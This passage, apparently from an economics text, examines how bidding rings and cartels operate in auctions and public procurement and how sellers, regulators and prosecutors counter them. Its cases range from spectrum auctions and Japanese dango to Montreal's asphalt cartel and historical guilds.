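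Asker used the knockout bids to infer what the stamps were worth to each dealer, then calculated the prices that competitive bidding would have produced. Sellers lost money on 27% of the lots the ring won, and the price of those lots was 17% too low on average. On up to 19% of the ring's lots, sellers received more than they would have without it. Bidders outside the ring probably lost at least as much as the sellers, because the ring either outbid them or made them pay more. The estimates come from lots on which two ring members competed in the knockout, so they are less reliable for lots that interested more members.

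A ring that includes most of the serious bidders can do far more harm. In 1919, when such rings were still legal in Britain, 81 London booksellers bought the library of Ruxley Lodge for £3,161. They then resold the books among themselves in private auctions called knockouts, which raised another £10,292. By those figures, the seller received less than a quarter of what the books were worth to the ring, although overbidding in the knockouts may exaggerate the loss.

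### Testing sealed bids in the laboratory

Hinloopen, Onderstal and Treuren (2019), in *Cartel stability in experimental first-price sealed-bid and English auctions*, tested Robinson's theory on 144 students. They put the students in groups of three, showed them what the item was worth to each member, and told them that only the member with the highest value was supposed to bid. Nothing enforced the agreement. At least one of the other two broke it in 92% of sealed-bid auctions and 68% of ascending auctions. Sellers received 98% of the second-highest value on average in sealed-bid auctions but 58% in ascending ones. The results were similar when the same three students stayed together.

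Several earlier experiments had found no clear difference between the formats. In some, the experimenters enforced the agreement, so nobody could cheat. Others used sealed second-price bids instead of an ascending auction, so the chosen winner could not respond when someone cheated. When students could pay one another after the auction, prices were very low in both formats. Sealed bids therefore help most against rings that do not expect to meet again. Road builders and dairies have rigged sealed tenders for years because they could punish anyone who cheated at the next tender.

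Sealed bids also sometimes award the item to someone who values it less than a rival bidder does. In the experiment by Hinloopen and colleagues, the student who valued the item most won 78% of the sealed-bid auctions and 93% of the ascending ones. This happens because sealed bidders have to guess how little they can offer and still win. A dealer who values a painting at 100 may offer 70 and lose to one who values it at 90 and offers 75. In a road tender, the same mistake gives the job to a builder with higher costs.

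Bidders may also overestimate the competition. Klemperer (2002), in *What Really Matters in Auction Design*, recounts how the Spanish bank BSCH bid more than 7 billion reais for a Brazilian state bank, over three times the runner-up's bid. He notes that managers who fear the embarrassment of overbidding may oppose sealed bids.

### Messages hidden in bids

When a seller auctions several items at once, bidders can use their bids to agree on how to divide the items. In 1999 Germany sold ten blocks of radio spectrum in an ascending auction that required each new bid to be at least 10% higher than the last. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and 20 million on blocks 6 to 10. Adding 10% to 18.18 gives almost exactly 20. T-Mobil, Mannesmann's only serious rival, understood this as an offer for each company to take five blocks at 20 million. T-Mobil bid 20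 million on the first five blocks and left the others alone, and the auction ended after two rounds.

Bidders can also use their bids to send threats. In an American spectrum auction in 1996–97, U.S. West was competing with McLeod for licence number 378, in Rochester, Minnesota. U.S. West bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two licences in Iowa that McLeod had seemed certain to win. McLeod understood that the last three digits referred to the Rochester licence and stopped bidding for it. McLeod then outbid U.S. West in Iowa, so the threat cost U.S. West nothing.

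The seller can make such messages harder to send by requiring round numbers or fixed increments. After these auctions, the American regulator made bidders choose from a list of permitted amounts. It later also hid who had placed each bid, including in a large 2008 auction. A company that cannot tell who has outbid it in Iowa is unlikely to connect the bid with its conduct in Minnesota. Hiding bidders' identities also deprives honest bidders of information, since an operator may want to know which competitor will run the neighboring network.

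Concealing the winner's name can also disrupt a ring that collects payments from whichever member wins, because the ring needs to know whom to charge. If the seller announces only the price, a member can buy through a shill, deny it and keep the whole gain. The seller also has to hide the names of registered bidders, or the ring may work out who bought the item by elimination.

Uniform-price auctions, in which all winners pay the lowest winning bid, let bidders threaten each other in a different way. Suppose two buyers want to share 100 units equally. Each bids 90 for its first 49 units and 10 for its 50th, so both pay only 10 per unit. To win more than one extra unit, either buyer would have to beat the other's bids of 90, which would raise the price of every unit to about 90, so neither has a reason to try. Klemperer reports that Britain's electricity regulator suspected implicit collusion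 of this kind in the wholesale market. He adds that it is harder to organise when bidders do not know how much will be on sale, because they cannot tell which of their bids will set the price.

### Reserve prices and weak bidders

A reserve price, the lowest price a seller will accept, limits the damage a bidding ring can do and is most important when the ring has no outside competition. Suppose an item is worth nothing to the seller, and two buyers each value it at some amount between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. In an ascending auction without a reserve price, honest buyers pay 33 on average, while a ring of the two pays nothing. With a reserve of 50, the seller earns 41.7 on average from honest buyers and 37.5 from the ring, counting unsold items as zero.

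A seller who knows the two buyers are colluding should set a higher reserve. The ring buys whenever the higher of its two values exceeds the reserve r, so average revenue is r(1 − r²/10,000), which peaks at 38.5 when the reserve is about 58. With a ring of five, the best reserve is about 70. But with two buyers, a reserve of 58 leaves the item unsold a third of the time, compared with a quarter at a reserve of 50. Governments often dislike this risk. According to Klemperer, officials are embarrassed when nothing sells and the press calls the auction a failure.

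Switzerland sold four mobile-phone licences in November 2000 with a reserve price of one-thirtieth of what Britain and Germany had raised per inhabitant. The government allowed bidders to join forces until the last minute, and in the week before the auction the number of bidders fell from nine to four. No bidder could take more than one licence, so all four paid the reserve price. Klemperer argues that low reserves also encourage tacit collusion. A strong bidder can either force up the price until weaker bidders leave or share the items with them and end the auction early, and a low reserve makes sharing more profitable.

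The Swiss auction also had trouble attracting outsiders. In an ascending auction, the company that values an item most can always outbid the rest, so others may decide that preparing a bid is a waste of money. One company gave up on the Swiss auction after its consultants explained this. When the drug maker Glaxo offered £9 billion for Wellcome in 1995, two competitors considered bids of about £10 billion and £11 billion, but neither made one, because Glaxo would probably have outbid them. A sealed bid gives a weaker competitor some chance of winning, but it doesn't guarantee that one will appear. In Britain's 1991 sale of television franchises by sealed bid, the existing broadcaster in the Midlands realised that nobody else had prepared the detailed plans required and won with an offer of one-twentieth of a penny per inhabitant.

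Klemperer proposes combining open and sealed bidding in what he calls an Anglo-Dutch auction. The price rises openly until two bidders remain, and each then makes a sealed final offer no lower than the current price. In the painting example, if the partner breaks the agreement, the outsider drops out at 60 and the two ring members remain. The chosen winner can't respond to his partner's sealed bid, so the partner may win by offering slightly more than the chosen winner expects. The open stage usually eliminates the bidders who value the item least, which reduces the risk of selling it to someone who values it much less than another bidder does.

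### Minimum prices and average bids

Some public buyers reject any bid below a minimum price, because a builder who bids too low may abandon the job. A price war then cannot push the price below the minimum, so the rule limits how severely a cartel can punish a member who cheats, even though it seems to protect sellers from competition.

In the two-firm example, with a cartel profit of 100 per period and a discount factor of 0.6, staying in the cartel is worth 125 to each firm and cheating is worth 100. If a minimum price left each firm a profit of 20 per period even during a price war, cheating would be worth 100 + 0.6 × 20/0.4 = 130, and the cartel would collapse. The firms' combined profit, which the buyer pays, would then fall from 100 to 40 per period.

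Chassang and Ortner argue from Japanese procurement data that minimum prices can both destabilise cartels and attract new bidders. Their 2019 study found that introducing a minimum price could lower winning bids, which would make little sense if the firms had been competing. But a more patient cartel would survive the same minimum price. At a discount factor of 0.9, staying in the cartel is worth 500 and cheating only 280. If the firms were never colluding, the buyer just pays more. A minimum price is therefore risky unless the buyer has good reason to suspect a cartel and some idea of how fragile it is.

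For years, Italy tried to avoid unrealistically low bids by awarding many public works contracts to the bid closest to an average of the bids, after officials had set aside the most extreme ones. Builders expressed their bids as discounts from the maximum price. An efficient builder had no reason to offer its best discount, because a bid far from the average would lose.

The rule also let a ring move the average. Suppose ten independent builders each offer a discount of 10%, and five ring members also bid. Four of them offer no discount and the fifth offers 6%. The average discount is 7.1%, so the ring wins with the 6% offer even though ten builders would have done the job for less. Excluding extreme bids makes this harder, but a ring can respond by submitting more of them. In an ordinary lowest-price tender, extra losing bids would not help a ring win.

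Timothy Conley and Francesco Decarolis (2016) developed tests for coordinated entry and bidding in these auctions and checked them against a court case that had revealed which firms worked together. They then found signs of coordination in a larger set of Italian auctions. When buyers switched to awarding contracts to the lowest bidder, many firms left the market, which suggests that some had been there mainly to submit bids that helped a group win. But in a separate study, Decarolis had found that the switch worsened contract performance as well as lowering prices, so the average-bid rule had addressed a real problem.

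### When publishing prices helps sellers

In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual companies charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions, hoping that buyers would use the figures to find cheaper suppliers. Within a year, average prices for those grades had risen by 15–20%. Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard (1997) concluded that neither growing demand nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the increase.

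A more likely reason is that publication exposed discounts. A concrete supplier that secretly offers one builder a lower price can win the order without starting a price war. If an official list soon reveals the discount, competitors can match it, and other customers may demand it too. The authority had in effect helped rivals detect cheating sooner.

Publishing prices has worked better where many small customers can act on them. Itai Ater and Oren Rigbi found that supermarket prices in Israel fell by 4–5% after the country required supermarkets to put them online. But Fernando Luco (2019) found that a similar policy for petrol stations in Chile raised margins by 9% on average. The outcome seems to depend on whether customers or competitors use the information more.

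Announcements of future prices can be more useful to competitors than lists of past prices. Container shipping lines used to announce rate increases several weeks in advance, often giving only the size of the increase. A line could announce an increase, wait to see whether the others followed, and withdraw it without having lost a customer. In 2016 the European Commission accepted commitments from 14 lines instead of deciding whether they had broken the law. Idowu and colleagues present the commitments as a change in market design rather than a punishment.

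For three years, the lines could not announce a price increase without giving the resulting price. Any future price they published had to show the main components of the total, and they could not charge more than that price while it was valid. They also could not publish it more than 31 days before it took effect, which is about when customers start to book. This gave customers figures they could rely on and competitors less time to react. But because the published price was only a maximum, a line could still charge less if the others did not follow. The commitments therefore made price announcements less useful as signals to competitors, but did not eliminate such signals.

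A corrupt official who holds sealed bids can tell a favoured company what it has to beat. In an open ascending auction, he has no secret bids to leak. A buyer can expose such favours without helping a bidding ring police its members by giving auditors the full record immediately and publishing the details later. The buyer can rarely hide who won, though, because people can see which company does the work, such as building a road.

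### New competitors and mergers

A newcomer outside a collusive agreement can take customers from its members. In 2005, France fined its three mobile operators, Orange, SFR and Bouygues, €534 million for exchanging information and dividing up the market. The government later reserved a fourth licence for a new operator, and Free Mobile launched in January 2012 with very cheap plans. In the months before the launch, the three existing operators each introduced a low-cost brand: Sosh, Red and B&You, respectively.

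Marc Bourreau, Yutec Sun and Frank Verboven (2021) asked why the operators had not introduced such brands sooner. They modelled how customers chose between plans and what each company would have earned from a different range. A cheap brand attracts competitors' customers, but some of the company's own customers may also switch to it. Before Free arrived, the three operators earned more if none of them launched a cheap brand, although each could have gained in the short run by launching one. After Free arrived, this restraint was harder to sustain because each could win more business from the others. Bourreau and his co-authors concluded that the new brands could be explained only as the breakdown of tacit collusion.

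The operators had coordinated on which products to offer rather than on an identical price, so comparing their prices alone might have missed the coordination. Customers gained considerably from the wider choice and somewhat less from the price cuts that followed. The conclusion depends on the model's estimates of unobserved profits, but the timing of the launches fits that conclusion.

According to Chassang and Ortner, entry weakens cartels because members find it difficult to coordinate with a newcomer and have less profit to share. But governments may have to pay for entry through tax breaks or subsidies, so it may make sense to encourage it only when they suspect collusion and have no cheaper remedy. The newcomer may also join the cartel or sell itself to a member.

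Competition authorities can prevent the last of these by blocking mergers. In 2002, in a case about the British holiday companies Airtours and First Choice, an EU court set out three conditions under which a merger is likely to make tacit collusion possible. The remaining companies must be able to observe one another's conduct and punish any company that cheats, and neither customers nor outside competitors must be able to undermine the arrangement. The court overturned the European Commission's ban on the merger because the Commission had not proved that these conditions were met. The first two closely match what a cartel needs under the stability condition.

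The number of firms can be a misleading guide to the risk of collusion. Four equal firms each need a discount factor of at least 0.75 to collude. If two of them merge and keep their combined half of the market, the other two each have a quarter and still need 0.75. The requirement falls to 0.67 only if the merged company gives up enough sales to leave all three with equal shares. A merger that creates one dominant company may therefore do more harm through that company's own power over prices than through collusion.

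The brewers Miller and Coors combined their American businesses in 2008, and the merger probably encouraged collusion. Soon afterwards, both the new company and its main competitor, Anheuser-Busch, raised prices. Nathan Miller and Matthew Weinberg (2017) estimated that prices were 6–8% higher than they would have been if the merged company and Anheuser-Busch had kept competing. American officials had approved the deal partly because Miller and Coors expected to save on transport by brewing closer to their customers.

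Chassang and Ortner say that most merger analysis still assumes companies will compete after a merger. They want authorities to estimate how much a merger would raise the likelihood of collusion, but say that nobody has yet built a practical method for this. Theory can show that several outcomes are possible after a merger, but only evidence from past mergers can indicate which are likely.

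## Rules for public tenders

Suppliers to public bodies usually expect to bid against one another again, so sealed bids alone give the buyer limited protection. If a city buys similar amounts of asphalt every year, each member of a bidding ring can count on a turn. The OECD (2025) adds that frequent, similar tenders help a ring punish a member who cheats, because the others can bid for the contracts they had set aside for that member. Public buyers often have to publish the results, so the ring soon learns whether everyone kept the agreement. Fixed specifications make the offers alike in everything but price, so the firms have less to agree on.

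The officials who run tenders are also not spending their own money, so they gain nothing from a low price. American government lawyers explained in a note to the OECD (2007) that officials sometimes keep quiet about collusion because they expect to be blamed for not preventing it. The US Justice Department therefore sends letters of praise to the superiors of officials who uncover collusion, according to a later American note to the OECD, *Public Procurement/Bid Rigging Issues* (2010).

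### The forms of bid-rigging

Rings combine a few basic methods, and each leaves the buyer a different opening.

| Method | What the ring does | Rules aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Cover bids | Chosen losers bid too high, or on terms the buyer cannot accept | Signed statements that each bid is independent |
| Suppression | Members stay away or withdraw their bids | Opening the tender to firms from elsewhere; asking absent firms why they did not bid |
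| Rotation | Members take turns winning | Irregular timing and contract sizes |
| Market allocation | Members divide up customers, areas or parts of a contract | Lots that do not match the number of bidders |
| Side payments | The winner compensates the losers, often with subcontracts | Disclosure of subcontractors; bans on hiring losing bidders |

Bid suppression, in which a firm agrees not to bid, is hard to notice because the buyer sees only the bids that are submitted. According to the OECD's *Business integrity and competition among public procurement suppliers in Quebec*, Quebec requires public buyers to send a questionnaire with the tender documents. It asks any firm that obtained the documents but did not bid to explain why. A colluding firm can still invent a reason, but it has to give that false reason in writing.

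### Subcontracts, joint bids and lots

Subcontracts can keep a bidding ring stable when taking turns would not be enough. Suppose two firms with a discount factor of 0.6 alternate in winning contracts that each bring a cartel profit of 100. For the firm due to lose the current contract, future wins have a present value of about 94 (60 from the next contract, 21.6 from its following turn, and so on). Undercutting its partner today would bring in 100, so it cheats. If the winner instead passes on half the profit through a subcontract, staying in the ring is worth 125 and the ring holds. Two firms need a discount factor of about 0.62 if they only take turns, compared with 0.5 if they share every contract.

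In its tender checklist, the OECD (2025) advises buyers to make bidders name their subcontractors, their owners and any relevant dealings with other bidders, such as buying materials from them. Some buyers also forbid the winner to hire a firm that bid against it. Such a ban can raise costs if the losing bidder is the only specialist nearby, and colluding bidders can get around it with invoices for work that nobody did.

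A joint bid openly removes a competitor. It helps the buyer if neither firm could do the work alone, but harms the buyer if both could. In 2014, two Danish road-marking companies bid together for state work in three districts, arguing that neither could serve all three alone. But the tender also allowed bids for single districts, which each company could have served, and in 2019 Denmark's Supreme Court ruled that the joint bid was illegal. Dividing a contract into lots can therefore create competition between firms that would otherwise have to bid together.

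Dividing a contract into lots can also make it easier for bidders to share. If two firms usually bid and the buyer offers two lots of equal value, the obvious agreement is for each firm to take one. The OECD advises buyers not to make the number of lots equal to, or a multiple of, the number of likely bidders, and not to offer identical contracts at the same time or one after another.

An unusually large contract makes a ring harder to sustain because the gain from cheating rises while the value of future collusion stays the same. Suppose the two firms share every contract and one offers a possible profit of 200 instead of the usual 100. Staying loyal is worth 100 now and 75 later, or 175 in total, but cheating earns 200. The ring can survive if it cuts its price until the profit is no more than 150, because at 150 loyalty is worth 75 + 75, as much as cheating. The buyer then saves 50, even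 though the firms are still colluding.

Large contracts may also shut out small companies, and honest builders need to plan their work. The OECD's checklist tries to address both concerns by suggesting that buyers announce future projects in general terms but withhold exact values and dates. Simple, standard forms make bidding cheaper and attract newcomers, so the town should vary what it buys and when but keep the paperwork predictable.

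Buyers can easily give rival bidders a reason to meet. If bidders need to see a site, the checklist recommends against bringing them there together. Officials should answer questions online, without revealing who asked, and send the answers to every bidder. They should also keep the names and number of bidders secret while the tender is open.

Most of these measures appear in shorter form in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Fighting Bid Rigging in Public Procurement* (2012), which governments revised in June 2023. The current version recommends that governments check whether joint bids and subcontracts create a risk of collusion, keep records of losing bids as well as winning ones, and consider rewarding officials who detect rings. It also recommends that the first firm to confess be exempt from debarment or excluded for a shorter time. The recommendation is not binding. The OECD's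 next report on how governments have applied it is due in 2028.

### What bidders certify

Since 1985, most companies bidding for US federal contracts have had to sign a Certificate of Independent Price Determination. Under the text in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Solicitation Provisions and Contract Clauses*, the bidder certifies that it set its prices without consultation with competitors aimed at restricting competition. It also certifies that it has not disclosed its prices to competitors and will not do so before the bids are opened or, in a negotiated purchase, before the award. Finally, it certifies that it has not tried to persuade anyone else to bid or stay away to restrict competition. The certificate remained in place after a rewrite of the federal purchasing rules in September 2025, and Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27 and 45* (2025) describes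 the changes to that part of the rules as mostly minor.

When bidders sign a certificate promising not to show rivals their prices before the deadline, prosecutors need to prove only that a signatory knowingly made a false statement, without proving an agreement. A manager who shows a rival his price before the deadline has broken this promise even if the rival ignores it, and he can go to prison for up to five years. The threat of this charge can also persuade one member of a bidding ring to testify against the rest.

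The American note to the OECD describes the case of Air Van Lines, a moving company. Every six months, the Defense Department asked movers for their rates, published the five lowest for each route and let the others match the best one. On busy routes, more than 40 companies often did so and then shared the work, so a mover could get more of it by entering under several names. Air Van rented its name to another mover. It filed the rates that mover dictated and received a dollar for every hundred pounds the mover shipped. Prosecutors decided not to bring an antitrust charge, but Air Van pleaded guilty to making a false statement in its certificate and paid more than $140,000.

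The OECD's *Certificate of independent bid determination* (2009), a model form based on a Canadian one, lets a bidder declare that it has talked to competitors if it names them and explains why they talked. This leaves room for legitimate joint bids. The form also covers discussions about whether to bid and about submitting a bid that deliberately fails to meet the specifications.

However, a firm that has agreed not to bid does not sign a certificate, so certificates can expose bid suppression only through the firms that do bid. They probably also do little to deter managers who already risk a longer sentence under the Sherman Act than for signing a false certificate. They are most useful to prosecutors who can prove that rivals talked but cannot prove what they agreed.

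### Dango in Japan

*Dango* is Japanese for talking something over, and for decades it was also the ordinary name for bid-rigging in public works. Officials typically invited about ten companies to bid for a project, and the companies met to choose the winner, often favouring whoever had worked on the site before or had waited longest for a contract. Bid-rigging had been a crime since 1941, but only if the firms meant to undermine a fair price or make an improper profit. In 1968 a court in Otsu held that the offence did not cover builders who were trying to avoid ruinous competition and earn a reasonable return.

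Some of the buyer's own staff helped to run the bidding ring. Many officials had a personal interest in keeping the system going because, on retirement, they took jobs with the companies they had hired, a practice known as *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". A contractor with steady, profitable public work could afford to employ them, and former officials knew whom to ask about coming projects and the secret maximum price.

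The steel-bridge scandal of 2005 involved 47 firms in two clubs, one of 17 and one of 30. They shared out bridges ordered by the construction ministry and by the Japan Highway Public Corporation, which built the country's toll motorways. A former director of the corporation, by then working for one of the bridge builders, drew up the plan for sharing out its contracts. Prosecutors said he had cleared the plan with serving executives.

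One of those executives was the corporation's vice-president. Courts convicted him of assisting the ring and of breach of trust, because he had arranged for the corporation to split a viaduct contract so that more companies could get a share of the work. The split cost the corporation tens of millions of yen. In 2006 the Tokyo High Court fined 23 companies a total of more than ¥6 billion and gave their managers suspended prison sentences.

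In 2002, Japan's parliament passed a law aimed at officials who help bidding rings, after a case in Hokkaido in which city officials had told builders who should win. The law covers officials who order bid-rigging, name a preferred winner or leak secret information. The competition authority can require a public body to investigate its own staff and correct its procedures. The body must then demand compensation from officials who caused a loss deliberately or through gross negligence, and consider disciplining them.

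At first the law contained no criminal penalty and relied on public bodies to pursue their own employees. At the end of 2006, after the bridge case and the arrests of several prefectural governors, Parliament added a prison term of up to five years or a fine of up to ¥2.5 million. An official who leaks the maximum price to a single company can now be convicted even if prosecutors cannot prove that he took a bribe or that the bidders had an agreement. Some local governments removed the temptation to leak the maximum price by publishing it in advance, but this also let rings see how much they could charge.

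Japan's four largest builders, Kajima, Obayashi, Shimizu and Taisei, promised at the end of 2005 to give up dango (bid-rigging). In 2018 prosecutors charged all four with rigging contracts for a magnetic-levitation railway between Tokyo and Nagoya, and courts later convicted them. The customer was a private railway company, so a law about public officials could not have prevented the collusion.

### Integrity pacts and outside monitors

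A certificate binds only the bidders, but the integrity pact, which the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International developed in the 1990s, also binds the buyer. Officials promise not to take bribes or favour anyone, and companies promise not to pay bribes or collude. An independent monitor, often an engineer or lawyer working with a citizens' group, reads the specifications, attends the evaluation and follows the work until it is finished. A company that breaks the pact can lose the contract or its deposit, and the buyer may refuse its future bids. These penalties are contractual, so the buyer can impose them without waiting for a criminal conviction.

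The evidence on results is thin. Mexico requires "social witnesses", independent observers who publish a report, for its largest federal purchases. The OECD has cited an estimate that they saved the state electricity company about $26 million in 2006 and increased the number of bidders by more than half. But officials assigned witnesses based on the size of the purchase, and the estimate does not show what would have happened without them. An EU programme that ended in 2021 tried integrity pacts in 18 projects across 11 countries. It selected the projects individually, so comparing them with other contracts would reveal little about the pacts' effects.

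Australian agencies often hire a probity adviser or auditor to monitor a large tender. The agency chooses and pays this person, who may hesitate to criticise a client that could offer more work. Even an independent monitor sees the buyer's side of a tender but rarely the bidders' private meetings. Monitors can therefore notice a leaked price or a specification written for one company more easily than a bidding ring that submits plausible bids.

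### Montreal's asphalt suppliers

In October 2009, a Canadian television programme reported bid-rigging, bribery and intimidation in Montreal's construction industry, and the province of Quebec set up a police task force within days. Witnesses at a later public inquiry described an asphalt cartel that had existed since 2000 and eventually included all six suppliers to the city. Members of construction rings used a golf code, in which a game starting at the fourth hole with nine players meant that the others should bid more than $4.9 million. Informants in city offices revealed which outside companies had asked for a project's plans. Ring members then telephoned these companies repeatedly, threatened them in person and, if they won anyway, sabotaged their equipment.

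In *Bid rigging and entry deterrence in public procurement*, Clark, Coviello and colleagues (2018) used the investigation to measure what the cartel had cost. They collected bids for 662 asphalt contracts from 2007 to 2013 in Montreal and in Quebec City, about 250 kilometres away, where nobody had alleged collusion among asphalt suppliers. Both cities bought asphalt by sealed bid at the same time of year, and before the investigation their prices had roughly followed the price of crude oil.

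| | 2007–2009 | 2010–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, average winning bid per ton | $75 | $67 |
| Quebec City, average winning bid per ton | $57 | $63 |
| Montreal, bids per contract | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Quebec City, bids per contract | 3.7 | 3.3 |

Montreal's price fell by about $8 while Quebec City's rose by about $6, so the investigation appears to have lowered Montreal's price by nearly $14, or 18%. After adjusting for differences such as asphalt type and distance from the plant, Clark and his co-authors estimate the reduction at about $10, or 13.5%. Three companies that had previously supplied only private customers began to bid for city contracts. Compared with Quebec City, Montreal gained 1.6 bidders per auction, and about half of that increase came from existing suppliers bidding more often.

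Most of the fall in prices came from the original suppliers no longer coordinating their bids. Even in auctions that none of the newcomers entered, winning bids were almost $9 lower after the adjustments. The researchers also estimated suppliers' costs from their later bids and calculated what the six original firms would have charged if they had competed without the newcomers. By this calculation, entry accounted for at most 22% of the price reduction.

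They conclude that buyers facing a cartel like Montreal's should focus less on attracting bidders and more on stopping bidders from communicating. This advice may not suit a market with only two or three suppliers, who may not compete as vigorously as six can once collusion stops. In Montreal, keeping outsiders' names from the cartel would have helped both to attract bidders and to stop communication.

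The result depends heavily on Quebec City, whose price increase accounts for roughly two-fifths of the unadjusted effect. According to the Competition Bureau's *14-month sentence for an engineering executive charged with rigging bids* (2024), an executive admitted that engineering firms had divided up Quebec City's infrastructure contracts between 2006 and 2010. The study would understate the cartel's effect in Montreal if asphalt suppliers in Quebec City had also colluded and stopped when the police began investigating, and overstate it if they had started colluding afterwards. Adding data from the cities of Laval and Lévis barely changed the estimates.

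Quebec City had also begun to bar any supplier from winning contracts in more than half of its boroughs in a year. The OECD warns that such limits can help firms share contracts among themselves, though they can also keep a dominant supplier from driving out its competitors. Clark and colleagues found no effect on bids in Quebec City.

### Joint work by buyers and prosecutors

Buyers have the bids and prosecutors can search offices, so neither can easily build a case alone. According to a 2026 American note to the OECD, the Procurement Collusion Strike Force, which the US Justice Department set up in November 2019, brings together federal prosecutors, the FBI and inspectors general (the internal watchdogs of government agencies). It also trains purchasing staff to recognise suspicious bids.

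Several of its recent cases concern military bases. In April 2026, a former member of the US Air Force pleaded guilty to bid-rigging, bribery and conspiracy to commit wire fraud. According to the GSA Office of Inspector General, prosecutors said the scheme had made the Air Force overpay by more than $37 million, and he agreed to pay back $1.4 million. A team that looked only for price agreements might have missed the bribes. The Department of Justice's *Nevada Man Pleads Guilty to Rigging Bids* (2026) describes a simpler scheme in which suppliers sometimes told one another exactly what to quote for projects worth $1.8 million in total.

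Other governments are trying to build similar links. Pachnou (2026), a competition specialist at the OECD, lists twelve EU countries taking part in two EU-funded projects against bid-rigging, which run until 2026 and 2027. In April, Canada's Competition Bureau (2026) issued a warning to bidders that also explained how to report a ring anonymously or apply for immunity. The OECD recommends putting this information in the tender documents, where an employee preparing a cover bid would see it.

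## Self-regulation by guilds, professions, exchanges and firms

Members of a trade usually know more about one another's work than buyers or prosecutors do, so governments have often let them set and enforce their own rules. But a trade body with the power to expel a candle-maker for adulterating his wax can also use that power to keep prices up, by expelling members who sell too cheaply.

The power to expel members can hold together a cartel that would otherwise collapse. Suppose ten members of a trade equally share a cartel profit of 100 per period, and each also earns 60 per period from ordinary work, which he would keep earning in a price war. With a discount factor of 0.6, a member's share of the cartel profit is worth 10/0.4 = 25, while undercutting the others brings in 100 once, so every member would cheat. If the trade's governing body expels a cheat, he also loses his ordinary income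 from the next period on, worth 60 × 0.6/0.4 = 90. Cheating is then worth only 100 − 90 = 10, less than the 25 from staying loyal, so the cartel holds.

### Guilds under the eparch of Constantinople

A guild was an association of people in one occupation, usually with the exclusive right to practise it in a particular place. Around 900, the Byzantine emperor Leo VI issued rules for about twenty guilds in Constantinople. He addressed them to the eparch, the official who ran the city. The rules, known as the Book of the Eparch, appear in English in Freshfield's *Roman Law in the Later Roman Empire* (1938).

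Many of the rules protected customers. Perfumers had to watch one another for debased goods, and grocers' weights had to carry the eparch's seal. A would-be notary had to know a legal manual by heart and draft a deed in front of the members. Other rules limited what members could charge. Grocers could add about a sixth to the market price. The heads of the fishmongers' guild reported the night's catch at daybreak to the eparch, who set the price. Offenders risked flogging, shaving and expulsion.

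The book also protected members from competition. A notary who tried, without good reason, to take a monastery's business from a colleague owed ten gold coins, at least five times the highest fee he could charge for a document. Soap-makers could not teach their craft to outsiders without permission. Dealers in raw silk, linen and Syrian goods pooled their money to buy imports and shared them out by contribution, so a foreign merchant could not get them to bid against each other. Silk dressers had to buy raw silk at a price that their guild and the silk merchants' guild had fixed together, so one of Zeno's successors was requiring buyers to agree on a price four centuries after Zeno had outlawed such agreements among sellers.

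*Guilds, Price Formation and Market Structures in Byzantium* (2009) argues that Byzantine guilds, unlike Western ones, did not jointly fix prices, because they lacked the market power and official support. This is more plausible for the prices they charged, several of which the eparch controlled, than for the prices they paid for silk.

### Did European guilds protect quality or income?

Western guilds often had more freedom, and historians disagree about how they used it. Epstein (1998) argues in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe* that craft guilds existed mainly to make apprenticeship work. A master who trains a boy recovers the cost only once the boy is useful but still earns little. If a competitor can hire him away then, nobody will want to train apprentices. A guild can make every master in town respect the contract, but only if every master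 has to belong. Epstein therefore calls guilds "cost sharing rather than price-fixing cartels".

Epstein also doubts that guilds had enough control to fix prices. In Vienna in 1736, only 32% of more than 10,000 master artisans belonged to a guild. Town councils often let outsiders work, and others set up in suburbs beyond the guilds' reach. Where guilds did regulate prices, he says, they set maximum prices and minimum quality.

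Ogilvie (2014), in *The Economics of Guilds*, accepts that evasion was common but points to what people paid to join guilds or to work outside them. In the 16th century, the Paris grocers' guild charged a journeyman, a trained worker who was not yet a master, about nine years' wages to join. In 1706, unlicensed wigmakers in Paris were bribing guild officials with one or two years' wages to leave them alone. Few people would pay so much if guild privileges had no effect on their income. Ogilvie also lists industries that grew once guilds lost power, such as wool weaving in Brno in the 1760s. These cases are weaker evidence, because governments may have acted against guilds where trade was already expanding.

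A quality rule can keep prices up. In 1661, a German weavers' guild refused to put its seal on Jacob Zeyher's cloth, complaining that it was terrible and that his very low prices hurt the guild. Zeyher replied that his customers in Offenburg wanted the cloth that way. According to Ogilvie, guilds usually punished bad work too mildly to deter it, and wholesale merchants did their own inspections. Training was often just as lax. Fewer than a tenth of new masters in the Rouen ribbon-makers' guild had served a guild apprenticeship, and more than half were masters' sons who had not served one. If Rouen was typical, Epstein's explanation would not hold for most of the people it is meant to cover.

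The main dispute became whether such cases were typical. Epstein (2008), in *Craft guilds in the pre-modern economy*, accused Ogilvie of treating one industry in Württemberg, in south-west Germany, as representative of Europe. Ogilvie (2008), in *Rehabilitating the guilds*, replied that guilds' long survival did not prove they were efficient. Ogilvie (2020), in *Thinking Carefully About Inclusiveness*, draws on much broader evidence, with 17,384 observations from 23 societies. Across 1,102 guilds, the average fee for becoming a master equalled 276 days of a labourer's wages. In a separate sample of 499 guilds, 37% of members were sons of existing members.

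Prak, Crowston and colleagues (2020), in *Access to the Trade*, see guilds as more open than their reputation suggests. In their records of over 100,000 masters in 27 towns, most were immigrants or locals unrelated to existing members. Ogilvie's figures are compatible with this, since 63% of the members in her sample were not members' sons. An outsider could often join if he could pay the fee, which gave existing members part of what he would gain from the monopoly. Membership lists leave out people who could not afford the fee and nearly all women, whom guilds barred. Although the lists are good evidence that most guilds were not restricted to members' families, they provide little support for the idea that guild prices were competitive.

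Prak and colleagues describe a butchers' guild in the Dutch town of 's-Hertogenbosch whose members owned a fixed number of stalls in the meat hall. In the later 18th century, every member was the son or son-in-law of a butcher, and the guild admitted some as toddlers. In 1770 the commander of the local garrison complained that his soldiers were paying too much for meat, and the town let in outside sellers. The butchers protested that the newcomers charged less only because their meat was bad. The town restored the guild's privileges on condition that it kept prices down, an arrangement similar to the eparch's system.

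### Professions that judge their own members

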